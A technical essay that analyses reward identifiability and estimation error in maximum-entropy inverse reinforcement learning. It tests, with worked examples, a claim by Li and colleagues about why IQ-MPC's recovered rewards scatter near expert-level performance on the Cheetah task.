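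In the two-state gait, suppose every available action takes the robot from A to B or from B to A. The robot can never reach both A and B from the same state, so they are not linked. Adding 1.8 to the reward at A and subtracting 2 at B then changes no decision, and the scatter of 2.8 and −1 is possible even with a state-only reward. If the robot can also stall, it can reach both A and B from A, which links them. Shaping would then have to add 1.8 at A for a stride and 0 for a stall, which a state-only reward can't do. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant, which produces no scatter.

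Cheetah's true reward depends only on speed, so a restriction of this kind would suit the task reasonably well, but Li and colleagues did not impose it. Their formula subtracts a value from Q(s,a), and the result can depend on the action in any way.

### More experts, more environments

Another approach is to observe several experts that share a reward function but have different discount factors or act in environments with different transitions. Cao and colleagues proved that two such soft-optimal experts can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that no shaping other than a constant shift leaves both experts' policies unchanged.

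The two-state gait, with stalling allowed, satisfies this condition. Under the true reward, a second, more short-sighted expert with γ = 0.5 takes a stride 73% of the time in both states, like the first expert. Under the shaped reward, it would take a stride 84% of the time at A and only 59% at B, because the high reward at A would offset less of the loss at B. Observing the second expert therefore rules out the shaped reward.

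Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the condition easier to check. They combine both experts' transition matrices and discount factors into a single stacked matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent columns. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the requirement is the same as for a state-only reward with a single expert.

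Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of experts helps when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A bonus that depends only on the weather doesn't change any decision, so it can't be inferred from behaviour. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can still help, and the condition is easier to meet with fewer features.

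A deadline has a similar effect to having several experts, because an expert with two steps left weighs the future differently from one with fifty. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward that stays the same over time can be identified up to a constant if the final reward is known and the agent can reach the states by sufficiently varied paths. If the reward may change over time, it is again ambiguous at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) deals with this by looking for the reward that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. Li and colleagues had one expert, one environment and a discounted objective without a deadline, so none of these results narrows down their reward.

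### Suboptimal experts

Demonstrations from less skilled experts can also help if a fully optimal expert is available. Poiani and colleagues assume a known limit ξ on how much less return each weaker expert gets than the optimal one. If a weaker expert takes an action that the optimal expert avoids, ξ limits how bad that action can be, and so puts an upper limit on ζ. When each expert always chooses one action in a given state, ζ for the weaker expert's action can be at most ξ. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 5, the limit falls from 100 to 5.

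Poiani and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead from one state to the same next state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows only that its action earns at least as much as the other. If a weaker expert takes the other action and is known to fall at most ξ = 0.5 short of optimal, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs of rewards. The weaker expert adds no information if it behaves just like the optimal one or if ξ is too large. For example, if the weaker expert is optimal for a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, their general bound gives ξ = 10, which is no better than having no limit.

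These limits apply only to ζ. V is still constrained only by the bounds on the reward, so weaker experts do not remove potential shaping or the scatter it can cause between A and B.

Demonstrations from a single suboptimal expert, without an optimal one, narrow down the reward even less. Lazzati and colleagues also define a feasible set for this case, which contains every reward function under which the expert's performance is within a given amount of optimal. This set includes every reward function that makes the expert exactly optimal, and usually many more. The Cheetah demonstrations came from a trained program that may well not run optimally, so the larger set is probably the relevant one.

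Cao, Rolland, Poiani and their colleagues ask whether the set of fitting rewards shrinks, but they don't compare the scatter of recovered rewards at high and low true rewards. Baheri (2023), in *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposes measuring ambiguity as the average distance between pairs of reward functions, a single number that can't show where they disagree. One could still test the role of ambiguity by repeating the plot in a small task where two experts, or a state-only reward, determine the true reward up to a constant. If recovered rewards still scattered more near the expert's level, ambiguity could not be the cause.

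## Theory: what the maximum-entropy objective selects

Ambiguity alone could make the recovered rewards vary at any level of performance, so the explanation by Li and colleagues depends on how the objective chooses among the reward functions that fit the expert. They write that it selects "the one with the highest entropy", but the entropy in the objective is that of the agent's behaviour. A reward function only assigns scores and has no entropy. The penalty on large rewards decides between reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well.

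### Entropy of behaviour, with reward weights as multipliers

The method starts from features φ(s,a), which are numbers that describe a state-action pair, such as speed or energy use. Adding up the features along a trajectory, with discounting, gives its feature counts. Many policies can have the same average counts as the expert, and Ziebart's rule is to take the one with the most entropy, because it assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations show. The 2008 version maximises the entropy of a distribution over whole trajectories. The 2010 version maximises the policy's causal entropy, which also works when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer write the problem as

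maximise H(π) subject to E_π[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ)] = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ)]

There is no reward in this problem. It appears when one solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that replaces each constraint with a term that multiplies its violation by an adjustable weight. With θ for the weights, the expression becomes

H(π) + θ · (E_π[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_expert[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ)])

For fixed θ, the best policy maximises entropy plus the sum of θ · φ(s,a) over a trajectory. This is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and the reward r(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a), so we can read the multipliers θ as reward weights. Reversing the sign of the expression gives the objective of the two-player game between reward and policy, and the weights stop changing once the policy's feature counts match the expert's.

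Suppose speed is the only feature. The recovered reward is then θ times the speed, and matching the expert's average speed determines θ. Every step at 8 m/s gets the same recovered reward, so the residual variance there is zero whatever weight the objective gives to entropy. IQ-MPC's networks can instead give a different value to every state and action. The scatter requires this flexibility, which is unrelated to entropy.

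Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, but some surveys and textbooks describe it in a way that suggests the distribution is over rewards. Arora and Doshi introduce entropy methods as a way to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions", but the formula they give next maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues also refer to a distribution over reward functions before they maximise the entropy of trajectories. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the purpose of the principle as "to obtain the unique reward function", although the entropy is again that of a distribution that matches the expert's features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) more accurately describes the principle as selecting a probability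 distribution over trajectories.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives a probability to every reward function compatible with the demonstrations. The spread of rewards under this distribution at one state and action would be a between-solution variance. Maximum-entropy methods return a single reward function, so they have no distribution over reward functions whose entropy they could maximise.

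### Three trajectories

Gleave and Toyer prove that if transitions and the starting state are not random, the maximum-entropy model gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Without discounting, a trajectory's return is therefore the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. Suppose Cheetah can follow only three trajectories and the model has a separate feature for each, so it must reproduce the demonstrated frequencies exactly.

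| Trajectory | Demonstrated frequency | Logarithm | Return relative to the long strides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, long strides | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Fast, short strides | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.50 |

The two fast trajectories have equal returns, and the slow one's return is 1.50 lower. The returns are determined only up to an additive constant, since adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

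Suppose the expert uses long strides 60% of the time, short strides 30% of the time and the slow trajectory 10% of the time. With a feature for each trajectory, the return of the long strides must be log 2, or 0.69, higher than that of the short strides. But if the only feature is whether a run is fast, the model only has to give the two fast trajectories a total probability of 0.90. The demonstrated frequencies have an entropy of 0.90 nats, while splitting that probability evenly, 0.45 each, gives 0.95 nats, the highest possible under this constraint. The maximum-entropy solution is therefore the even split, in which the two fast trajectories have equal returns.

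Maximum entropy reduces the spread among the expert's trajectories. *MEReQ* (2024) gives the general rule that policies with equal expected reward are equally probable, and that a policy becomes exponentially more likely as its expected reward rises. This rule does not give different rewards to equally good behaviour.

The example also does not determine how each trajectory's return is divided among its steps, because potential shaping can move reward from one step to another.

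### Equivalent rewards tie

Gleave and Toyer describe maximum entropy as a way to break ties between reward functions, by choosing "the reward function whose corresponding policy has maximal causal entropy". Li and colleagues may have meant this and shortened it. The rule works when two reward functions lead to different policies with the same feature counts. But reward functions that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same soft-optimal policy, and therefore the same entropy, so the rule can't choose between them.

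They also have the same value under the full objective. Shaping changes a policy's average reward by −(1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)], which depends only on the potential of the starting state. The expert and the learner start from the same states, so this term cancels when the objective subtracts the learner's average reward from the expert's.

In the two-state gait, both strides had a true reward of 1, and shaping changed their rewards to 2.8 and −1. If runs start in state B, shaping lowers every policy's average reward by 0.2, including the expert's, which falls from 1 to 0.8. The unpenalised objective therefore has the same value for the true reward, which has no scatter, as for the shaped reward, which has a residual variance of 3.61.

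The entropy term determines the gaps between the Q-values of actions within one state, but it does not determine the differences between states, which produce the scatter in the gait.

### The penalty makes the choice

For the chi-square penalty, the function φ in the objective of Garg and colleagues is φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), and a smaller α means a stronger penalty. If the policy is fixed, each state-action pair contributes

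ρ_expert · (r − r²/(4α)) − ρ_π · r

where ρ_expert and ρ_π are the occupancies of the pair. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives ρ_expert · (1 − r/(2α)) = ρ_π, and therefore

r = 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_expert)

With α = 0.5, the value that Li and colleagues use, the reward is 1 minus the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. It is 0.5 if the learner visits the pair half as often as the expert, 0 if both visit it equally often, and −2 if the learner visits it three times as often. The reward can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit.

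Changing the penalty changes the recovered reward, even with the same demonstrations and entropy term. For the pair that the learner visits three times as often, the formulas of Garg and colleagues give −0.42 with a penalty based on the squared Hellinger distance and −0.5 with one based on total variation. In their analysis, the penalty affects the best Q-function for a given policy but not the best policy for a given Q-function. They also trained agents with several penalties on a simulated spacecraft landing, using one expert trajectory and ten seeds. The chi-square and Hellinger versions performed similarly, so one cannot tell from good imitation which reward function the training has selected.

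The chi-square penalty also breaks the tie between shaped rewards. It depends on the mean square of the reward over the expert's steps, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. If two equivalent rewards have the same mean, the one with lower variance has the smaller penalty.

In the two-state gait, if runs start in state A, the mean reward is 1 both with and without shaping. The mean square is 1 for the even rewards and 4.6 for the shaped ones, so with α = 0.5 the penalties are 0.5 and 2.3, and the objective selects the even rewards. The penalty is the only term that chooses among equivalent reward functions, and it works against scatter among the expert's steps, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues need.

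### Rewards vanish as the learner catches up

According to the formula, the recovered reward approaches zero as the learner's visits approach the expert's. It can't reach zero everywhere, because a learner with only an entropy bonus would act at random. Garg and colleagues note that the learner's final policy is close to the expert's but may not equal it.

A single decision shows how these two effects balance. Suppose the expert pushes 90% of the time and coasts 10%, with α = 0.5.

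| Entropy weight β | Learner pushes | Reward for pushing | Reward for coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 0.13 | −1.16 |
| 0.0001 | 89.998% | 0.00002 | −0.0002 |

With β = 1, the learner stops at 78.4%, where the difference of 1.29 between the two rewards is just enough to keep it there. With β = 0.0001, the weight used in IQ-MPC, a tiny difference is enough to keep the policy where it is, and both rewards are almost zero.

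A network has to estimate the ratio of visits, and in a continuous task the examples it learns from hardly ever repeat exactly. If the true ratio is 1 and the network implicitly estimates 1.2, the reward is off by 0.2, a thousand times the larger of the two rewards in the last row. For a learner that imitates well, errors in the ratio would therefore account for nearly all the variation in reward among expert-level steps.

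The correlation of 0.87 with the true reward on Cheetah suggests that IQ-MPC had not reached this ideal solution. Rewards of a few ten-thousandths could in principle correlate with the true reward, since correlation ignores scale, but errors of ordinary size would hide the relationship. The recovered rewards probably reflect remaining mismatches between learner and expert, or how the networks generalise.

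### A penalty on expert and learner data

The formula above assumes that the penalty covers only the expert's steps. In practice, Garg and colleagues also penalised rewards on the learner's steps in continuous tasks, because this made training more stable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. If half of the penalised data comes from the expert and half from the learner, each pair contributes

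(ρ_expert − ρ_π) · r − (c/2)(ρ_expert + ρ_π) · r²

where c is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (1/c) · (ρ_expert − ρ_π)/(ρ_expert + ρ_π)

This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. IQ-MPC also applies its penalty to both kinds of data, with 1/(4α) in place of c. With α = 0.5, c is 0.5, so the recovered rewards lie between −2 and 2 if the data are evenly mixed.

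| Learner's visits divided by expert's | Reward, penalty on expert data | Reward, penalty on mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 10 | −9 | −1.64 |

The choice of data for the penalty changes where errors in the ratio affect the reward most. Suppose a network's estimate of the ratio can be 20% too high or too low. When the true ratio is 1, the reward ranges over about 0.4 under either penalty. When the true ratio is 10, the range is 4 with the penalty on expert data. With the penalty on mixed data, it is only 0.14, because the reward is already close to its limit. The reward under the mixed-data penalty therefore varies most where the learner matches the expert.

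This could spread the rewards near expert performance if the steps that the learner visits too often are the slow ones. The spread would then come from the penalty and estimation error, not from entropy. However, the calculation assumes that relative errors are equal everywhere. Slow steps are rare in Cheetah, so their ratios may be harder to estimate, which would add scatter at low rewards.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that training with the mixed penalty is equivalent to a least-squares problem with fixed targets. With IQ-MPC's settings and an even mix, the network fits a recovered reward of 2 to every expert step and −2 to every learner step. Where the expert and learner behave alike, nearly identical steps have opposite targets. The best fit there is the average, zero, but each training example still pulls the network's output toward 2 or −2. The targets are consistent in regions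 that only the expert or only the learner visits.

IQ-MPC differs from this analysis because its penalty includes the learner's steps. A policy can then change the penalty by visiting different states, so choosing actions in proportion to exp Q is no longer exactly optimal. Al-Hafez and colleagues train an additional critic to correct for this, but Li and colleagues' policy update contains only Q and the entropy term.

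The other difference is that IQ-MPC stores its earlier attempts and includes them in the penalty, whereas the rest of the objective uses the soft values of the current policy. The sum in the denominator then contains the stored visits, and with an even mix and c = 0.5 the formula becomes

r = 2(ρ_expert − ρ_π)/(ρ_expert + ρ_stored)

Early attempts are mostly slow, so slow steps may be common in the store. For example, a fast step with an expert occupancy of 1, in arbitrary units, a current occupancy of 0.8 and a stored occupancy of 0.3 would have a reward of 0.4/1.3 = 0.31. A slow step with corresponding occupancies of 0.1, 0.08 and 1 would have a reward of 0.04/1.1 = 0.04. The learner falls short of the expert by 20% in both cases, but the reward for the fast step is more than eight times as large. The same relative mismatches would therefore make the recovered rewards vary more at high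 speeds. Counting the slow and fast steps in IQ-MPC's store would show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

### How little the entropy term weighs in IQ-MPC

IQ-MPC uses an entropy weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of what Garg and colleagues used in their continuous-control experiments. Cheetah's six controls each range from −1 to 1, so the policy's entropy is at most 6 log 2, or 4.16. The bonus for acting completely at random is therefore about 0.0004 per step, compared with recovered rewards of up to 2. In the example with three trajectories, this weight would shrink the gap between the fast and slow returns from 1.50 to 0.00015.

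Li and colleagues prove that their policy update moves towards the solution of the objective, but the proof assumes β = 1, ten thousand times the value in their experiments. A small weight can still affect training indirectly, because the entropy bonus influences which actions the policy network proposes and so which data the system collects. However, the bonus's direct contribution to the recovered reward is too small to produce visible scatter.

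This makes the two accounts easy to tell apart. If the entropy term causes the near-expert spread, retraining with β = 0 should remove most of it. If the penalty determines the pattern, removing the entropy term should change little, but doubling α should roughly double the standard deviation of the recovered rewards, because both formulas are proportional to α. The α prediction could be tested with rewards recovered from the Humanoid Walk models that Li and colleagues trained with different values of α, as long as the learners behave similarly.

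### Choosing among reward functions directly

In 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed a rule that selects among the reward functions themselves, by taking the centroid, or average, of a bounded set of reward functions that fit the expert. This rule is closer to the literal claim of Li and colleagues than the maximum-entropy objective is, because the centroid weights all members of the set equally, as does the highest-entropy distribution over that set.

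Suppose the set contains every reward function of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a) in which V(s) lies between 0 and 10 in each state, independently of the others. The average of V is then 5 in every state. With γ = 0.9, the centroid again gives all of the expert's steps the same reward, 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and gives less to actions the expert avoids. Drawing one reward function at random from the set would make the expert's rewards vary, but as much on its slow steps as on its fast ones.

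### From "evenly distributed" to higher variance

The argument of Li and colleagues therefore fails at the step from the many rewards that fit to the one that training selects. The entropy term doesn't distinguish between equivalent reward functions. The chi-square penalty does, and it favours rewards that vary less among the expert's steps. Their conclusion that rewards near the expert should vary more doesn't follow from the objective, although the pattern in the plot may still be real.

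A more charitable reading is that "evenly distributed" refers to behaviour, but varied behaviour alone does not make the recovered rewards vary. A maximum-entropy learner spreads its probability over all the good ways of running, so the recovered reward has to support many different strides. Steps with a high true reward would then be more varied than steps with a low one. But if ten kinds of stride all have a recovered reward of 0.8, the variance of that reward is still zero.

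The missing premise is that equally good steps get different recovered rewards, and that these differences grow near the expert's level. Estimation error could cause this. Suppose a network's reward estimate for each kind of step has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If there is only one kind of slow step, all slow steps share the same error, so it adds no variance among them. With ten equally common kinds of fast step, the expected variance is 0.036. Entropy could therefore contribute to the near-expert spread by making fast running more varied. But with a weight of 0.0001 it would add very little variety, and a trained Cheetah's steady running, which repeats the same stride, may well be less varied than its first few steps from a standstill.

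## Statistical theory: where a recovered reward is estimated precisely

Estimation error would produce the near-expert spread if it varied more from step to step at high true rewards. Statistical theory mostly suggests the opposite, because demonstrations contain the most information about what the expert often does. But if the expert hardly ever varies its behaviour, the demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined.

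### Common and rare actions

For a soft-optimal expert in an environment without randomness, the recovered reward is β log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γν(s′), and the expert's policy determines only the first term. Suppose the expert visits a state n times and takes a certain action there with probability p. The observed frequency of the action has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Since the logarithm has slope 1/p at p, a small error in the frequency becomes an error 1/p times as large in the log-probability, which therefore has a variance of about

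(1 − p)/(np)

With 100 visits, the standard deviation of the estimated log-probability is 0.03 for an action with p = 0.9 and 0.44 for one with p = 0.05. The approximation holds only if the action occurs at least a few times. An action with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 visits, in which case its estimated log-probability is minus infinity.

The expert's usual actions therefore have the most precise log-probabilities, the reverse of the reported pattern. Differences in the number of visits probably strengthen this effect. If Cheetah spends 50 of the 500 steps in each demonstration getting up to speed, it takes nine times as many fast steps as slow ones. If the fast and slow steps are spread over equal numbers of states, each fast state gets nine times as many visits as a slow one, so its standard deviations are a third as large.

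Cheetah's controls are continuous, so one can't count how often each action occurs, but the same thing happens when one fits a smooth distribution. If one fits a normal distribution to 100 observed values of a single control, the estimated log-density has a standard deviation of about 0.07 at the centre and 0.64 at three standard deviations from it.

This error would not be visible in the plot by Li and colleagues, because their temperature β of 0.0001 reduces an error of 0.44 to 0.00004. Nearly all of the recovered reward comes from ν, and the reward's sampling variance depends on how training selects ν.

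### What an expert that never varies leaves open

With reward weights θ and trajectory features f, the maximum-entropy probability of a trajectory in a deterministic environment is proportional to exp(θ·f). The derivative of one demonstration's log-probability with respect to θ is f minus the average f under the model. The covariance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which measures how much one demonstration reveals about θ. Here it equals the covariance of the features, so with n demonstrations

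Cov(estimated θ) ≈ Cov(f)⁻¹/n

If a feature hardly varies between the expert's runs, the demonstrations provide little information about its weight. Suppose the only feature is 1 for a fast run and 0 for a slow one, and a fraction p of the expert's runs are fast. The information per run is p(1 − p). With 100 demonstrations, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.33 if 90% of runs are fast and about 1.0 if 99% are. In the second case, there is also a 37% chance that all 100 runs are fast, which makes the best-fitting weight infinite.

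This agrees with the earlier calculation. At 99%, the log-probability has a standard deviation of only 0.01 for a fast run and about 1 for a slow run. The expert clearly prefers fast runs, but it is unclear by how much.

Random transitions also change a trajectory's features, and this part of the variation reveals nothing about the expert's preferences. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that information about those preferences then comes from feature advantages, which measure how much an action changes the expected future features compared with the policy's average action in that state.

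### The skill of the demonstrator

The information argument compares demonstrators of different skill, whereas the plot by Li and colleagues compares steps within one reward function learned from one expert. "Near the expert" could be confused with "from a near-perfect expert", so it helps to work out the effect of skill separately.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses 10,000 times between two actions whose true rewards differ by 1, and the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature.

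| Temperature | Better action chosen | Standard deviation of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.023 |
| 0.42 | 92% | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.025 |
| 0.125 | 99.97% | 0.07 |

The estimate of the reward difference is most precise when the demonstrator makes a mistake about 8% of the time. If the choices are noisier, the difference is harder to detect, and a nearly perfect demonstrator makes too few mistakes for us to estimate its size well.

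Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect in simulations of random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. They applied Bayes' rule exactly to demonstrations of up to 30 steps and, with enough data, inferred the reward better from a demonstrator with a temperature of 0.1 than from a perfectly rational one. They also proved that in some one-state problems a noisy demonstrator's policy completely determines the reward, while a rational demonstrator's policy gives no information about it, because a rational demonstrator always takes the better action, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10.

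Imperfections other than noise can also make rewards easier to infer. In a simulated driving task with four candidate reward functions, Chan and colleagues compared drivers that planned three steps ahead with drivers that planned seven. The average negative log probability assigned to the true reward, where lower is better, was 0.69 for the three-step drivers and 1.38 for the seven-step drivers, compared with 1.39 (log 4) for guessing. With the longer horizon, all four rewards led to practically the same driving. These gains require a correct model of the demonstrator. Treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations.

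In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared demonstrations with other feedback, such as asking which of two trajectories is better, and found demonstrations most useful when the human is highly rational. In their grid worlds, pairwise comparisons became more informative than demonstrations when the human was very noisy, because a noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a large number of trajectories. This corresponds to the top of the table and the result of Chan and colleagues to the bottom, so the two findings are compatible.

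Li and colleagues' expert may well be nearly deterministic. If so, some reward weights would be poorly determined, but that alone would not show at which speeds the errors would appear.

### Precision at different levels of performance

Suppose the only feature is a run's average speed, and the expert's runs average 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. With 100 demonstrations, the estimated weight on speed has a standard deviation of 1/√(100 × 0.25) = 0.2 per m/s. Relative to a run at 8 m/s, the recovered return has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a run at 7 m/s and 1.2 for a run at 2 m/s. The estimate is most precise at the expert's average speed and gets less precise farther from it.

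The behaviour determines only differences in return, so this result depends on where one sets the zero point. If we define the return of a run at 0 m/s as zero, the standard deviation is 0.4 at 2 m/s and 1.6 at 8 m/s. Reward functions from repeated training would then vary more near the expert's level. This variance is between trained models, so it can't explain scatter in a plot of one model's rewards.

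Recovered returns scatter only if the model includes a second feature that doesn't affect the true reward, such as stride length. The true weight of this feature is zero, but its estimated weight will be slightly off, so runs at the same speed with different stride lengths get different recovered returns. The size of this scatter is the error in the weight multiplied by the spread of stride lengths.

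If stride length and speed are uncorrelated in the demonstrations, the error in the stride weight is typically 1/(√n σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the expert's stride length. Among runs whose strides vary as much as the expert's, σ cancels, and the typical scatter this error causes in the recovered reward is 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 demonstrations. The expert's consistency does not matter here, because less varied strides make the weight more uncertain but reduce its effect on the reward by the same factor. Among slow runs with strides three times as varied as the expert's, the scatter would be 0.3.

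The points in the plot come from the learner, though, and its strides may vary more than the expert's. If the standard deviation of stride length is 1 cm for the expert and 5 cm for the learner, the typical scatter at the expert's speed rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A nearly deterministic expert and a less regular learner could therefore produce considerable scatter near expert performance. But the scatter would be larger there than at low speeds only if the learner's fast runs also varied more than its slow ones in features whose weights the demonstrations leave uncertain.

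### Bounds for finite data

For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved how fast the estimate improves with the number of demonstrations. They analyse the maximum-entropy objective with bounded features, bounded weights and a fixed time horizon. They also assume that every change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour, which excludes potential shaping. Their result does not require the expert to visit every state. In a deterministic environment, and if the true reward is linear in the features, the typical squared error of d weights is about

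βd/n

In earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, the error fell only as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a lower bound, so no other method can improve on theirs by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Random transitions can increase the error.

How error is measured matters for the near-expert spread. The theory uses the Hessian norm, which weights each error by the curvature of the objective in that direction. In a deterministic environment, the squared norm equals the variance of the error in return across trajectories of the best-fitting policy, divided by β. In the speed example, β and d are both 1, and the weight's variance of 0.04 multiplied by the speed variance of 0.25 gives 0.01, which is d/n. If the expert's speed varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the weight's variance would be 1 and the speed variance 0.01, so the error by this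 measure would still be 0.01. But the standard deviation of the recovered reward at 2 m/s, relative to a run at 8 m/s, would rise from 1.2 to 6.

The bound therefore guarantees precision for behaviour like the expert's, and very little for other behaviour. It also applies only once there are enough demonstrations, and in this example the more regular expert would require 25 times as many. IQ-MPC's reward comes from neural networks and has a chi-square penalty, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

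In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do not assume a linear reward, so they have to deal with potential shaping. From all reward functions that make the expert soft-optimal, they select the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's long-run visits. They prove that exactly one such function exists and call it the canonical least-squares reward.

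In the two-state gait, the expert strides 73% of the time and stalls 27%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31. At a temperature of 1, the least-squares rule adds 0.58 to both, which gives 0.27 for a stride and −0.73 for a stall. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so the rule recovers them up to a constant. Both strides now have the same reward, whereas the shaped version gave them 2.8 and −1. In general, though, the rule only picks a convenient representative, which can differ from the true reward by shaping.

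To estimate this reward, Belomestny and colleagues first fit a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, take its logarithm, and then apply the least-squares rule. They treat the demonstrations as one long chain of N steps and assume that there are finitely many actions and that every policy they consider gives each action a probability of at least α. With high probability, the squared error of the reward, averaged over the expert's visits, is at most a constant times

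β² (log(1/α) + 2) (Δ + Cτ/N)

Δ measures how far the best policy in the chosen class is from the expert's, and C measures how complicated the class is. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the chain's state barely depends on its earlier state. If τ is 100, 50,000 recorded steps carry only about as much information as 500 independent ones.

Since C also grows with log(1/α), the bound contains roughly the cube of log(1/α). If Q-values in a state can differ by a gap Γ, the policy class can contain the expert only if log(1/α) is at least about Γ/β. For a fixed gap, the bound then grows in proportion to 1/β as the expert becomes deterministic. The actual error need not grow at this rate, but the guarantee becomes weak for nearly deterministic experts, which also provide little information.

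They also give a rate for Q-functions known only to be smooth. With 18 state variables, as in Cheetah, and smoothness of order 2, halving the squared error takes about 45 times as much data. They prove that if every state can follow every other, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even one given the shaping term. Cheetah's deterministic transitions don't satisfy that condition, and its actions are continuous, so the factor of 45 only indicates how hard the problem can be.

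Averaging over the expert's visits also gives little weight to errors at rare steps. If slow steps make up 1% of visits and have errors of 1, while all other steps have errors of 0.1, the mean squared error is only 0.02. The bound allows much larger errors on slow steps than on fast ones.

Other guarantees concern only behaviour. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method finds a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal, and that the corresponding policy is close to the expert's. Neither guarantee bounds the error of the reward itself, so shaped rewards with very different values at single steps could satisfy both.

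### Bayesian uncertainty about the reward

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning multiplies a prior probability for each reward function by the probability of the demonstrations under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution over reward functions is called the posterior. More demonstrations narrow it, except in the directions of potential shaping, because changing the reward in those directions doesn't change the probability of the demonstrations. The data can't reduce the uncertainty there below what the prior allows.

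Observing an expert's choice can leave less uncertainty about the reward of the chosen action than about the rewards of the others. Suppose there is one state with ten actions, and each action's reward has an independent normal prior with variance 1. If the expert always takes the best action, observing its choice reduces the variance to 0.34 for the chosen action's reward, but only to 0.78 for each of the other nine. The variance falls more for the chosen action because its reward must be higher than nine others, whereas each of the others only has to be lower than that one. With two actions, the variance falls to 0.68 for both.

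Chan, Ghosal and their colleagues report single numbers for a whole inference, such as the information gained about the reward. They do not report how the uncertainty differs between steps with high and low true rewards, so their experiments can't show whether it is larger near the expert's level.

Ghosal and colleagues showed that a posterior also narrows when the learner assumes a more rational demonstrator, even if the demonstrator makes many mistakes, and that overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it. At IQ-MPC's temperature of 0.0001, an action whose Q-value is 0.01 lower than another's would be e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. A posterior computed with this temperature could be very narrow and still wrong.

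### Disagreement among cloned policies

Ensemble methods estimate uncertainty without a prior by training several networks on the same task from different starting weights, often on different resamples of the data, and measuring how much their outputs vary. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) uses the variance of a policy's output to measure how much a state differs from the training data, and supports this with experiments on an inverted pendulum.

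Disagreement-regularised imitation learning bases its reward on this variance. According to *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), the original method gives +1 where the variance among cloned policies is below a threshold and −1 elsewhere. The threshold is a high quantile of the variance on the expert's data. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) tested the method on a car-racing game, training five policies on resampled demonstrations and setting the threshold at the 98th percentile.

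By construction, 98% of steps in the demonstrations therefore earn +1, and the reward has a variance of about 0.08. If half of the unfamiliar steps crossed the threshold, the variance among them would be 1. A plot of this reward would show less scatter near the expert if steps with high true rewards resemble the demonstrations.

With one demonstration, the best version of the method scored 61% or 112% higher than the best cloned policy, depending on which expert supplied the data. These figures are optimistic because Petrazzini and Antonelo used the game's true score to choose which version to keep. For some learners, the five policies agreed almost everywhere, so nearly every step had a reward of +1 and the reward gave little guidance.

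The disagreement is about which action the expert would take, and the method does not try to recover the expert's own reward. Five policies can agree perfectly on an action even though potential shaping leaves its reward undetermined. Low disagreement on expert data therefore supports the calculation for log-probabilities but gives little information about ν.

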